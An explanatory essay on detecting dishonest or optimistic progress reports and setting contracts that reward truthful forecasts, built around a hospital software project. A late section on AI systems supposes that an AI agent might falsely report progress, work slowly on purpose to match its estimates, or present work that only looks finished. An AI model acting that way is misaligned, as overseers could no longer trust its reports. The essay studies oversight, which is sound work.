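The test becomes practical when the overseer can pool many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main version only when total movement is at least 3. Forecasts that start at 0.8 contribute an average of 0.16 each, so the overseer would need about 19 that have since come true or failed. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20 per cent more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. On a large betting exchange, price movement came close to matching the fall in uncertainty. Since ordinary forecasters move too much, moderate excess movement in a team's reports is no sign of deceit.

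The test also misses a pattern that should worry the manager more, in which the team starts every project far too confident. Suppose its forecast always starts at 0.8 and falls through 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0. Movement is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16, exactly what a rational forecaster would average. Nordhaus's test would detect the pattern if the manager had enough projects to compare. But a team can pass both tests with forecasts that have nothing to do with its work, unless the manager also checks how often the forecasts come true.

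Readiness dates are harder to test than probabilities, because there is no natural scale for how far they can move. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of revised averages, however erratic, could be typical of some rational forecaster, because a small chance of an enormous change in the other direction can balance the visible revisions. But a project's total time can't be negative, which gives the manager a rough limit on how often forecasts should grow to a given length. The team's first forecast put the total at six weeks. If that is the true average for such projects, at most half can later reach a forecast of 12 weeks, since otherwise the average would be more than six. By the same reasoning, at most a third can reach 18 weeks, and at most one in five can reach 30.

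Whatever the work is like, an honest forecaster should therefore have to say "six weeks" a third time, as happened at the hospital, in no more than a third of cases. Usually it should happen less often. If the work depends on one breakthrough that has a constant 1 in 6 chance each week, the team would still be working after 12 weeks about 11 per cent of the time. A third "six weeks" is a good reason to look harder at the project, but it isn't proof of anything.

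The manager may also misjudge this kind of evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If she follows the same pattern, she will be too alarmed by one missed date and too calm after two quarters in which no step was finished.

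### The planning fallacy

The tests so far compare the team's forecasts with one another. She can also compare them with how long other people's work has taken, which usually suggests a later date.

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports on the thesis students who finished 22 days late on average. The researchers also asked the 37 students when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These worst-case forecasts averaged 49 days, about a week less than the students took, and fewer than half of the students finished by their own worst-case date. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. An overseer who asks for a pessimistic date should not assume it is safe.

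The students' dates were still informative, because students who predicted longer times tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days. A biased date can therefore be useful if the overseer knows roughly how to correct it. Multiplying by the students' ratio of actual to predicted time, about 1.6, would turn the hospital team's first "six weeks" into about ten, though nobody knows whether that ratio applies to software.

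In another study, 104 students chose two tasks, one academic and one not, that they meant to finish within a week. On average they predicted 5.8 days for the academic tasks and took 10.7. For the non-academic tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, they predicted 5.0 days and took 9.2. They were 74 per cent sure of their academic dates but met only 37 per cent of them. The researchers told some students in advance that they would compare predictions with results, and those students were just as optimistic as the rest. This makes it unlikely that the students were merely trying to look good, and suggests that telling a sincere team "I'll be checking" won't make its predictions less optimistic.

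Buehler and colleagues recorded 78 students thinking aloud as they chose a completion date for a task. About 71 per cent of their thoughts concerned plans for the task, 7 per cent past experience, and 3 per cent problems that might come up. When students explained why they had missed earlier dates, independent raters judged their reasons more temporary and more specific to the occasion than those they gave for their friends' delays. In project reports, too, each delay has its own cause, such as an illness, a late delivery or a change in the rules. Every explanation may be true, but if something goes wrong every six weeks, the manager should expect something to go wrong in the next six, even though she can't say what.

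Remembering the past isn't enough to correct the bias. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer exercise and varied what the students did before predicting when they would finish it.

| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
| Recalled similar assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
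| Recalled them and worked out how this one could go the same way | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |

Only students who had to connect their past experience to the present task lost their optimism. Their predictions were as likely to be too long as too short, but the typical error was still about two days, as in the other two groups. Similarly, past experience can make the manager's estimates right on average, but she will still be wrong about particular projects.

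### Reference-class forecasting

In reference-class forecasting, the overseer applies this idea systematically, starting from how similar projects turned out. *Planning for the planning fallacy* credits the method to Kahneman and Lovallo and describes its three stages: assembling a class of similar projects, working out the distribution of their results, and comparing the new project with that distribution.

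The hospital's manager might begin by asking hospitals of similar size about replacing their appointment systems. She should write down what counts as similar before she sees the results, or she may unconsciously keep the cases she likes. She should also include abandoned projects, because a list of working systems leaves out the worst outcomes. Suppose she finds 20 projects and divides the time each took by its first estimate.

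| Time taken | Number of projects | Equivalent for a six-week estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No longer than estimated | 4 | By week 6 |
| Up to 1.5 times the estimate | 6 | Weeks 6 to 9 |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 4 | Weeks 9 to 12 |
| 2 to 3 times | 3 | Weeks 12 to 18 |
| More than 3 times | 1 | After week 18 |
| Abandoned after more than twice the estimate | 2 | Never |

When the team first said "six weeks", she could have read off a 20 per cent chance of finishing in that time, 50 per cent by week 9 and 85 per cent by week 18.

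The project is now in week 12 and unfinished, so the 14 projects that had finished by the equivalent point no longer resemble hers. Of the six that remain, three finished by the equivalent of week 18, one finished later and two never did. The team's latest date therefore has about an even chance of being right, and the system has a one in three chance of never working. Six projects are too few for much precision, but they give her a reason, missing from the team's reports, to plan for failure as well as delay at this stage.

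She should depart from these figures only for reasons she can check. For example, the team may have already moved all the old records, a step that delayed most of the other hospitals. An assurance that this team is unusually good is weaker evidence, since the other 20 teams probably said the same about themselves.

The best-known data for such comparisons come from public works, though they cover cost, not time. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, studied 258 transport projects worth US$90 billion. After allowing for inflation, rail projects cost on average 44.7 per cent more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 33.8 per cent more, and roads 20.4 per cent more. The choice of class matters because a planner who put a railway in the same class as roads would raise its budget by less than half of what railways have needed on average. Flyvbjerg (2006),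 in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes the first practical use of reference-class forecasting, which was to estimate the costs of large transport projects.

### Optimism or misrepresentation

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl concluded that error couldn't explain these underestimates and that the best explanation was lying. Flyvbjerg's later work with Dirk Bester instead traces overruns to planners who keep underestimating geology, market prices, changes of scope and complexity, according to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021). In their account, planners know that such things happen but still leave too little room for them. The size of the overruns doesn't show which explanation is right, because optimism, lying and the selection effect that Eliasson and Fosgerau described would all produce them.

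The overseer can correct the forecast without knowing whether optimism or misrepresentation skewed it. Flyvbjerg (2006) argues that reference-class forecasting bypasses both, because it relies on what happened to comparable projects rather than on anyone's account of this one. That holds only if the overseer controls which projects are compared, since the hospital's team could choose 20 projects that leave out the two that failed. A team can also shorten its first estimate to cancel any correction it expects, so the overseer does better to compare the actual durations of similar projects as well as their overruns.

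If she shows the team the figures and it accepts them and gives a later date, it is probably sincere. Its motives are harder to judge if it resists, because sincere teams may resist too. A dishonest team has good reason to say that the other hospitals were different, but the students Buehler and colleagues studied, who were sincere, also acknowledged their past delays and then forecast as if those delays had no bearing. Whether or not the team is sincere, she can ask it which of the other hospitals' delays can no longer happen here and how she can check.

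### Work without precedent

Reference-class forecasting needs similar past projects for comparison, and new kinds of work may have none. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects took while ignoring everything special about the present one, but only for work broadly like something people have done before. Buehler and colleagues add that past projects can seem too different from each other for people to compare them meaningfully. They also describe Montreal's Olympic stadium, which the mayor announced would have the first retractable roof ever built on a stadium. The city planned the roof for the 1976 Games and got it in 1989. Nobody in 1969 could have looked up how long such roofs usually take.

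The usual reply is to choose a broader reference class. Before the first retractable stadium roof, for example, there had been plenty of large structures with untried mechanisms. But a broader class gives a vaguer answer and leaves more room for argument about what belongs in it. An agent arguing for an early date will compare its work with routine projects, and one arguing for more time will compare it with famous disasters. The overseer can reduce this freedom by trying several reasonable classes. If they all give estimates longer than six weeks, she doesn't need to decide which class is best. If one gives two months and another two years, base rates can't help her much.

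She can also divide the work. Most of the hospital's project is ordinary work, such as building booking screens and training clerks, and other hospitals have records of how long those tasks take. Perhaps only the unreadable record format is new. She can estimate the ordinary part from past projects and treat reading the format as a breakthrough with an unknown chance of success. The total will still be very uncertain, but she will know where the uncertainty comes from and which part to test first.

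Asking an experienced outsider, as the essay also suggests, introduces a different bias. In the last of Buehler and colleagues' studies, observers overestimated how long other people would take to finish a task. An outsider's date may therefore be too late, even if it avoids the team's optimism.

A manager who knows only how long a project has been running can still make a crude estimate. If she asks at a random moment in the project's life, there is an even chance that it is still in its first half, with at least as much time ahead as behind. At week 12, that means a 50 per cent chance that the work will take at least 12 more weeks, twice the time the team is asking for. Managers don't ask at random moments, and almost any real knowledge of the work should replace this rule. But its estimate does grow with the time already spent, which the team's own estimate has not done.

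## Rewarding truthful dates and reports

The hospital's manager can compare the project with other hospitals' records without the team's help. But the team knows things about its own work that those records don't contain, and she can try to learn them by tying the team's pay to what it tells her. This is fairly easy for readiness dates, because everybody can later see when the system was ready. It is harder for progress reports that nobody else can check.

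### Fines for early and late delivery

Suppose the manager lets the team name its own readiness date, then fines it $1,000 for each week it finishes before that date and $3,000 for each week after. Without the fine for finishing early, the team would name a date years away to avoid being late.

To choose a date, the team can ask whether to add another week. The extra week costs it $1,000 if it would have met the date anyway and saves it $3,000 if not. Adding a week therefore pays as long as the team thinks it has more than a one in four chance of being late, so it stops at the date it expects to meet with 75 per cent probability. If the fines are a per week early and b per week late, the same reasoning gives:

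chance of meeting the named date = b / (a + b)

Suppose the team privately thinks it is equally likely to finish at any time between week 4 and week 12. Its expected fine depends on the date it names.

| Date the team names | Chance of meeting it | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| Week 6 | 25% | $7,000 |
| Week 8 | 50% | $4,000 |
| Week 10 | 75% | $3,000 |
| Week 12 | 100% | $4,000 |

The manager chooses which date the team reports by setting the ratio of the fines for finishing late and finishing early. Equal fines produce the date the team has an even chance of meeting, and a late fine nine times the early one produces its 90 per cent date. If she asks for both dates, with separate fines for each, she gets a range. When a week's delay costs the hospital three times as much as a week of the finished system sitting unused, the 75 per cent date is also the best one for her to plan around.

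Fines make the team state what it really believes, but that belief can still be wrong. A team as overconfident as the students Buehler and colleagues studied would sincerely name a date that is too early.

The fines have a worse flaw if the team controls its own pace. A team that named week 10 and could finish in week 8 saves $2,000 by holding the system back. It can avoid fines entirely by naming week 12 at the start and taking until then even if it could finish sooner, which gives the manager an accurate date but delivers the system later than necessary.

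### The Soviet bonus scheme

Soviet planners had a similar problem with factory output. A manager who understated what his factory could make got a lower target and an easier bonus. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed a 1971 reform that let factories choose their own targets. The planners proposed a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it. The factory could then raise or lower the target, and the bonus rose or fell by β for each unit of change. At the end of the year, the factory received a further α for each unit it produced above its chosen target, or lost γ for each unit it fell short. The scheme requires α < β < γ.

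Suppose α, β and γ are 7, 10 and 13 roubles, the tentative target is 80 units, and the bonus for meeting it is 1,000 roubles. A factory that knows it can make 100 units does best by truthfully promising 100, which gets it 1,200 roubles. If it still made 100 but had promised 80, it would get 1,140, and if it had promised 110, it would get 1,170.

When output is uncertain, the factory chooses a target it will meet with probability (γ − β)/(γ − α). This is the rule for the fines in another form, because each unit promised too few costs the factory β − α and each unit too many costs it γ − β. In the example both cost 3 roubles, so the factory chooses a target it has an even chance of meeting. Weitzman shows that a risk-averse factory will choose a lower target.

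Unlike the fines, this scheme never rewards a factory for holding back, because it still earns something for each extra unit. The hospital's manager could copy this by paying the team $2,000 for each week its promised date beats a reference date, adding $1,000 for each week it finishes before its promised date, and deducting $5,000 for each week it is late. Promising a week too late costs the team $1,000 and promising a week too early costs it $3,000, so it still names its 75 per cent date. But if it promised week 10 and can finish in week 8, it now earns an extra $2,000 for finishing early.

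Weitzman suggested using the scheme for government contracts where a firm knows far better than the government what a project will cost. He called it clever but was cautious about its practical effect. Some Soviet enterprises reportedly had trouble understanding it, and planners were sometimes unsure how strictly to apply it when something unexpected happened.

The manager pays bonuses and collects fines of this kind when the work is finished, but she may have to decide much earlier whether to keep paying for it. A small software firm may also have nothing to forfeit if the work fails. She then depends on reports of progress.

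### Paying for a breakthrough that only the agent sees

Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, find that the best contract relies on the agent's progress reports, even though the overseer can't verify them and they may be false. In a 2006 survey that the paper cites, 86 per cent of software practitioners said they had come across false reports, most often about estimates and project status.

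Their model fits the hospital if the team has to decipher the old record format before it can build a working system. Each breakthrough arrives at random, at a known average rate, while the team works. The team can instead spend the hospital's money on something else, in which case no breakthrough arrives. Only the team knows when it has deciphered the format, but everyone can see when the system works. The team has no money of its own, so the manager can reward success or stop the funding but can't impose a fine. Both sides know the project is worth finishing.

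If the project needed only one breakthrough, the manager would set one deadline and offer a reward that shrinks as the deadline approaches. Her best deadline is (1/λ) × ln((λΠ − c)/φ), where λ is the rate of breakthroughs, Π the value of the finished project, c the cost of funding it for one period, and φ what the team gains per period by diverting the money. A longer deadline makes success more likely, but she must also pay the team more, because it could divert funds until the deadline and will work only if working pays at least as well. If the team gained nothing from diverting funds, she would not need a deadline.

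A single deadline works badly when a project needs two breakthroughs. Suppose each takes three months on average and one month remains. A team that has made the first breakthrough, deciphering the format, has a 28 per cent chance of finishing. A team that hasn't has only a 4.5 per cent chance, so it gives up and diverts the last month's money. The manager would like to stop paying such teams, but if she asks who has deciphered the format and cancels the rest, every team will say it has.

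She could get an honest "no" by paying the team as much as it would gain from diverting the remaining money. The team would then have no reason to lie, and the hospital would save the rest of that month's funding. This would still end the project, whereas Green and Taylor found a way to continue it.

### The soft deadline

In their contract, the manager guarantees funding until a soft deadline. If the system isn't finished by then, she asks whether the team has deciphered the format. A team that says "yes" gets a short, hard deadline, and the funding stops if it misses it. A team that says "no" goes on probation, during which the manager may cancel the project at any time, with the same probability each day. The countdown to the hard deadline starts only when the team reports that it has deciphered the format, so a team that deciphers it during probation still gets the full short period to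 finish.

Green and Taylor note that the overseer can draw one cancellation date at random when probation begins and keep it secret, instead of drawing lots every day.

To see why lying fails, suppose the hard deadline is three months away and probation would also last three months on average before cancellation. These figures are illustrative, not the optimum that Green and Taylor derive. The table gives the chance that a team finishes if it keeps working and never corrects a false answer.

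| What the team has done | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Deciphered the format | 63% | 50% |
| Not deciphered it | 26% | 32% |

A team that truthfully says "yes" needs one breakthrough in three months and has a 1 − e^−1, or 63 per cent, chance of getting it. A team that falsely says "yes" needs two, and its chance is 1 − 2e^−1, or 26 per cent. If the second team instead admits that it hasn't deciphered the format, it has an even chance of doing so before cancellation and then a 63 per cent chance of finishing, or 32 per cent overall. Hiding a success also hurts a team, because it risks cancellation and gains nothing.

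A team could also lie by saying "yes" and divert three months' funding without trying to finish. This gains it nothing, because it would collect the same amount on average by going on probation and doing no work until the manager cancelled. Under the optimal contract, a team that hasn't deciphered the format does equally well by lying or telling the truth, while a team that has deciphered it does better by saying so.

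The random cancellation wastes less of the hospital's money than a fixed extension would. If the manager gave the team six more weeks for certain, it would have a 9 per cent chance of making both breakthroughs. An even chance of three months or nothing uses the same time on average but raises that chance to 13 per cent. The gamble is better because the team is so unlikely to make two breakthroughs in a short period.

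Green and Taylor's *Online Appendix for Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* gives formulas for the best contract in a particular case. Suppose the finished system is worth $1 million, funding costs $100,000 a quarter, diverting a quarter's funding is worth $50,000 to the team, and each breakthrough takes a quarter on average. The soft deadline falls just before month nine, and a team that reports success then has about four months to finish. During probation, the manager has about a 22 per cent chance of cancelling each month. About 79 per cent of projects finish before the soft deadline and 93 per cent finish eventually. The manager cancels the other 7 per cent, although all were worth finishing, because sparing them would remove the threat that makes the team work and report honestly.

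The contract doesn't require any progress reports before the soft deadline. In this model, a manager gains nothing by asking every week, because she wouldn't act on the answers. Green and Taylor also say the contract resembles the rules of research funders such as the US National Institutes of Health, which warned grant-holders that they risked losing some funding if a report was "extremely late" but didn't say exactly when. The funders don't decide at random, but leaving the cutoff vague works more like a soft deadline than a hard one.

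### What the agent reports and what it knows

Green and Taylor find that the manager gains by making progress reports slightly burdensome, for example by requiring a long form. This holds even if the form takes a liar no longer than an honest team. A team that considers lying at the soft deadline would certainly have to fill in the form, but a team that works honestly may finish before the deadline and avoid it. The manager can therefore allow more time after a reported success without tempting teams to lie. She does worse if the form is too burdensome, because she has to compensate honest teams for the trouble. She also does worse if she demands the form from every team that makes progress, however early.

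The manager could also keep the team from learning how far it has got, for instance by having outsiders test its work and withhold the results, but Green and Taylor show that she does strictly worse this way than with an informed team that reports to her. A team that doesn't know whether it has deciphered the format has less reason to give up near the deadline and nothing to lie about. But the manager then can't spare the teams that have succeeded, so any random cancellation hits them as often as the others.

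She can also choose where to divide the work. She does best if the stage before the report is somewhat harder than the stage after it, because the contract already allows more time for the earlier stage. If nearly all the difficulty falls in one stage, she learns little from the report. But a badly placed milestone is still better than none, even when only the team can see whether it has reached the milestone.

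### Setbacks that only the agent sees

Projects can also lose progress. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) models a project that needs a period of work without a setback. Setbacks happen by chance while the contractor is actually working, and each one sends the project back to the start. The contractor can idle and then invent a setback to explain the delay, or hide a real setback, idle for a while, and report it later.

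Suppose the hospital's team needs six uninterrupted months to transfer the old records, and a corrupted batch means starting again. In the best contract, the manager pays the running costs and gives the team a time budget of, say, 18 months. If the team succeeds, it receives a fixed fee and a bonus for each month left. If it reports a setback with more than six months left, the manager does nothing. If only four months remain, the team can no longer finish in time, so she either extends the remaining time to six months or cancels the project.

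Feng and colleagues (2021), in an earlier version of the paper, derive the chance of an extension as the time left divided by the time needed, which here is 4/6. The team has a two-thirds chance of getting six months and a one-third chance of getting none, so its expected time is still four months. Inventing a setback gives the team no extra time on average. Hiding a real one doesn't benefit the team either, because each month's delay reduces its expected reward by as much as the team gains from a month of idling.

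The manager must cancel some projects because of setbacks. If any sequence of reports kept the money coming forever, an idle team would send it. If the hospital's manager accepts every new request for six weeks, an idle team can keep its funding by repeating the request.

The number of extensions has no limit, so even the best contract produces some enormous overruns and some projects that the sponsor cancels before they deliver anything. Feng and colleagues mention the FBI's Virtual Case File, a software system that the bureau abandoned in 2005 after spending $170 million. Their model implies that an overrun or a cancellation isn't by itself evidence of bad oversight, though it doesn't show that the FBI managed this project well.

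### When the agent designs the reporting

So far the manager has decided what the team must report. In *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade*, the agent designs the reporting rules before the project starts and must follow them. It wants funding to last as long as possible, so it offers only enough information to persuade the investor to start funding the project.

If the project looks promising enough, the agent offers to announce only that the work is finished, and it delays that announcement. If the project looks less promising, the agent offers to report completion promptly and sets a date on which it will admit to a missed milestone. It chooses the latest date the investor will accept, because the admission would end the funding.

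When the hospital's team offers to tell the manager as soon as the system is ready, the offer may suit the team better than the hospital. The team has the stronger bargaining position, perhaps because nobody else understands the technology, so it can impose such terms. A manager with other teams to choose from can set an earlier milestone date herself.

### Judging a forecaster by one prediction

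The manager may also want to know whose forecasts to trust on later projects. She could track how often an adviser's monthly predictions are right and how often he changes them, but *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) shows why steadiness is a poor guide. If she could see his evidence directly, consistent evidence would suggest that he was well informed. But she sees only his reports, which any adviser can keep consistent whatever his evidence.

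They find that when the event has two possible outcomes and the manager's rule involves no randomness, she should ask for one prediction at a well-chosen moment, ignore everything the adviser says later, and hire him only if the prediction comes true. This gives the adviser an incentive to predict the outcome he thinks more likely.

The timing matters because a good adviser's advantage over a poor one is largest partway through. Suppose both are predicting whether the hospital's system will pass its test on 12 June. Each new clue points the good adviser in the right direction 80 per cent of the time and the poor one 60 per cent of the time, and both predict whatever most of their clues suggest.

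| Clues seen before predicting | Good adviser right | Poor adviser right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% |
| 25 | Almost 100% | 85% |

In this example, the gap is widest after five clues, at about 26 percentage points. Even then, one correct prediction proves little, because the poor adviser is right 68 per cent of the time. By the day before the test, almost anybody who has followed the project can predict the result.

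The manager doesn't have to commit to this rule in advance, so it is easier to use than the contracts above. But the adviser in the model can't affect the outcome. A team that predicts its own system will fail can make it fail, so the method suits an outside forecaster better than the people doing the work.

### Will the overseer really cancel?

Green and Taylor assume that the manager will keep to her terms. But when the secret cancellation date arrives, the project is still worth finishing, so she will want to carry on. If the team expects this, it has less reason to work or tell the truth. She could ask the hospital's finance director to hold the secret date and stop the payments, but that only helps if she can't overrule him.

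Feng and colleagues examine what happens when nobody can verify that the manager drew lots. She must then be willing to cancel a project after a late setback, which she will be only if some teams would idle during an extension. Her best response is to grant a longer schedule at the start, so that more projects finish before she has to decide whether to cancel.

A deadline is credible when missing it would be expensive or embarrassing for the overseer as well as the agent. *Deadlines in Product Development* (Zhang, 2015) describes how companies make deadlines binding. Lego publishes the dates of its development reviews in company guidelines that take a lot of work to revise. When one component of Adobe's Creative Suite 3 fell behind, its developer learned that Adobe would drop the component from the launch.

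Zhang argues for a hard deadline where Green and Taylor recommend a soft one, because she studies a different problem, in which the agent has no hidden milestone to report and nobody knows at first whether the product can work. Each failure makes success look less likely, so the firm has to offer a larger reward to keep the agent working. An agent who expects this has a reason to hold back effort early and earn the larger reward later. An early, hard deadline removes that reason, and the firm may prefer it even though it will sometimes end a product worth continuing. For the hospital, a soft deadline makes more sense if the team may have succeeded at something the manager can't see, and a hard one if the team may be waiting for her to raise her offer.

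### The ratchet effect

Even a well-designed bonus can fail when the team expects to work for the hospital again. Economists call it the ratchet effect when an overseer bases the next target on the latest performance. A good result then makes the next job harder, so the agent has a reason to hide how fast it can work.

The bonus pays the team $2,000 for each week its promised date beats the reference date. If the team can finish in week 6 but promises week 10 and delivers then, it gives up $8,000. But if it reveals its true speed, the manager may set the next project's reference date four weeks earlier. That would cost the team $8,000 on the next project, cancelling the gain, and another $8,000 on every project after that.

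Weitzman thought the Soviet reform reduced this problem but did not remove it. The authorities meant to fix the tentative targets and bonus rates for a whole five-year plan, so a good year would raise the next plan's targets but not the next year's. Zhang cites a study by Misra and Nair, who found that salespeople also held back effort to convince their firm that its sales quotas were hard to meet.

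The hospital's manager can fix the reference dates for several projects in advance, or base them on how long other teams take. Dates set years ahead may turn out to be far too easy or too hard to meet, and other teams' work may not be comparable. She should also be careful about using a team's record to correct its forecasts. If the team learns that fast work leads her to expect fast work in future, it may work more slowly than it could, and its record would then understate how fast it can work.

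### Where the assumptions fail for AI systems

Most of these contracts need an overseer who can commit to her terms, a project whose completion everyone can recognise, and an agent that values the reward. A company that develops AI values the reward about as much as any other contractor does, because it wants money and further business, but an AI system doing the work itself may not value it at all.

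It isn't clear what a bonus would mean to an AI agent, or whether the threat of cancellation would change what it does. In Green and Taylor's model, the agent is tempted to divert money for private benefit, and a deployed AI system may have no comparable motive. If it falsely reports progress for some other reason, a soft deadline may not stop it.

Fines for inaccurate dates could still be useful in training. A developer could have a system estimate how long thousands of tasks will take, and score each estimate with a penalty three times as large for lateness as for earliness. If training reduces the average penalty, it should push the estimates towards the 75 per cent date, even if money doesn't motivate the system. But as with fines, a system that controls its own pace could learn to work slowly enough to match its estimates, unless the score also rewards it for finishing sooner.

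An overseer can commit to stopping an AI agent more easily than the hospital's manager can commit to dismissing a team, because the overseer can set an automatic limit on the agent's time or computing budget. But Green and Taylor assume that a cancelled project never resumes, and the cancellation isn't final if the overseer can restart the agent from a saved copy.

The most doubtful assumption is that the overseer can tell when the work is finished. Green and Taylor's manager can tolerate progress reports she can't check because she pays only for a working system, which the team can't fake. The hospital would soon notice if its appointments disappeared. Someone who asks an AI agent for a data analysis or a large computer program may be unable to tell a finished job from one that only looks finished. Paying on completion then rewards a convincing false claim, so the overseer has to examine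 the work itself.

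## Inspecting the work instead of the report

The hospital's manager can ask to see the appointment system itself, but she would learn little from much of what the team could show her. She needs to look for results that the team could produce only if the work was going well.

### What makes a milestone informative

A milestone is a result that the overseer can check before the work is complete. It is informative if the team could hardly have reached it without real progress and if teams that reach it usually finish.

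"The design is mostly agreed" is a poor progress report because nobody can show that it is false. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, complained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a team can announce that planning is complete almost whenever it likes. He wanted milestones defined so sharply that programmers couldn't deceive themselves about whether they had reached them. A demonstration of the booking screen is easy to check but easy to stage. Moving nine clinics' records into the new database takes real work, but it predicts little if the tenth clinic's records are in a format that nobody can read. The manager would learn more from seeing the team read 100 of the tenth clinic's records.

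Milestones can also slow the work down. Kim (2025), in *Managing a Project by Splitting it into Pieces*, compares a project that needs one hard breakthrough with the same project split into two easier ones. Finishing the first part shows the overseer that the agent has been working, so she can safely extend the deadline. But the split may make the whole project take longer, and even when it doesn't, it can lower the chance of finishing when little time is left. Suppose the undivided project takes 12 months on average and each half takes 6. With 24 months left and no extension, the split project has a 91 per cent chance of finishing and the undivided one 86 per cent. With only 3 months left, the split project has a 9 per cent chance and the undivided one 22 per cent, because two breakthroughs rarely come in so short a time. For projects of intermediate value, Kim finds that the overseer should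 start with the split version and switch to the undivided one if the first part isn't finished by an intermediate date.

The date on which an agent reaches a milestone is also informative. Wolf (2018), in *Informative Milestones in Experimentation*, studies projects that may turn out to be impossible, such as those that venture capitalists fund in stages. The earlier the first success comes, the more strongly it suggests that the project is feasible. But as in Zhang's study of deadlines, the agent has a reason to hold back effort early, because a more pessimistic investor offers a larger reward. Wolf finds that the investor should reward early successes more generously and give those agents longer to finish. She also finds that the investor should, if possible, replace an agent whose first success comes late and continue the project with someone else.

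An overseer can also check whether the final date has moved after earlier milestones were missed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, does this every year for the Pentagon's most expensive programmes. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), two of the 32 large programmes auditors examined closely had officially postponed their first usable delivery by more than a year. Another eight had postponed tests or production decisions that come before delivery, and GAO doubts that those eight can keep their current delivery dates. The official date for the Navy's Columbia-class submarine had slipped by 6 months, although the programme estimated that the first ship was at least 18 months late.

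The hospital's manager can make the same comparison without understanding software. If the records arrive three weeks late and the readiness date doesn't move, the team must have shortened a later step. She should ask which one, and whether it was testing.

### Technology readiness levels

Engineers use a nine-level scale to describe how mature a new technology is. The table paraphrases the short definitions in the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels* and adds what each level might mean for a program that reads the hospital's old records.

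| Level | What the developers have shown | Example for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | A programmer finds a pattern in the old files |
| 2 | A concept for using them | The team sketches a program that would read the files |
| 3 | Proof of concept | The program reads one record |
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | It reads 100 records on a programmer's computer |
| 5 | The technology works at laboratory scale | It passes those records to the new database |
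| 6 | A pilot-scale prototype works in a relevant environment | It converts one clinic's records on the hospital's network |
| 7 | A full-scale prototype works there | It converts a copy of all the records |
| 8 | The completed system passes its tests | The appointment system passes the receptionist's test |
| 9 | The system works in operation | Staff use it every day |

The scale suits an overseer because a rating depends on what the technology has already done and under what conditions, rather than on an estimate of the remaining work. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide*, first issued in 2020 and still the standard its auditors cite, recommends that a technology reach at least level 6, and preferably level 7, before developers build a product around it. If the technology falls short, the programme can keep working on it, choose a more mature alternative, or relax its requirements.

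A technology at level 6 of 9 is not two-thirds finished, because GAO has found that moving up a single level can take several years and gets harder near the top. According to the guide, a rating doesn't show whether a programme will meet its schedule, and experts consider a rating out of date after one to six months. An overseer who hears "level 6" should therefore ask when the demonstration took place and what has changed since.

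### Immature technology and delay

GAO's guide supports its recommendation with four products that the agency studied in 1999.

| Product | Readiness levels at the start | Cost growth | Schedule delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armor submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

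Four products are too few to establish much, and the two that ran late were also much more ambitious. The Jaguar's new technologies, by comparison, were adaptive cruise control and voice-activated controls. GAO notes that the Comanche's delays had other causes, including changes in its scope and funding.

More recent evidence covers more programmes but has the same weakness. The Pentagon's fast route is meant to produce a working prototype or a fielded system within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO reviewed entered it with immature technologies. Of the eight still on the route, seven have technologies that need more development before use in the field. The F-15EX fighter entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But it is a new version of an old aircraft, so it might have gone faster than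 most programmes anyway.

Waiting for a technology to mature also takes time, but that time doesn't count as a delay if the programme hasn't officially started. The rule may therefore improve a programme's record more than it speeds up delivery. It still helps the overseer, who learns whether the hard part works before she pays for everything else.

Overseers can also use readiness levels to detect a lack of progress that spending figures don't show. By 2008, the US Army had spent five years and $12 billion on Future Combat Systems, a programme it later cancelled. The programme was halfway through its schedule and budget, but GAO found that 42 of the 44 critical technologies were still immature.

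### Earned value

Most of the hospital's project is ordinary work, for which readiness levels are of little use. Earned value, a method for tracking such work, compares what the finished parts should have cost with what the team has spent.

Suppose the project has a budget of 100, in thousands of dollars, and should take 20 weeks. Before work starts, the manager and the team divide it into ten parts, give each a budget of 10, and plan to finish one every two weeks. At week 10 she needs three figures:

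- The plan called for five finished parts, so the planned value is 50.
- The team has finished four parts, so the earned value is 40.
- The team has spent 60.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost index | Earned ÷ spent = 40 ÷ 60 | 0.67 |
| Schedule index | Earned ÷ planned = 40 ÷ 50 | 0.8 |
| Projected cost | Budget ÷ cost index = 100 ÷ 0.67 | 150 |

The finished work should have cost 40 but cost 60, so the project is 20 over budget, and each dollar has bought 67 cents' worth of planned work. If the manager had compared only the 60 spent with the 50 planned, the project would have looked 10 over budget.

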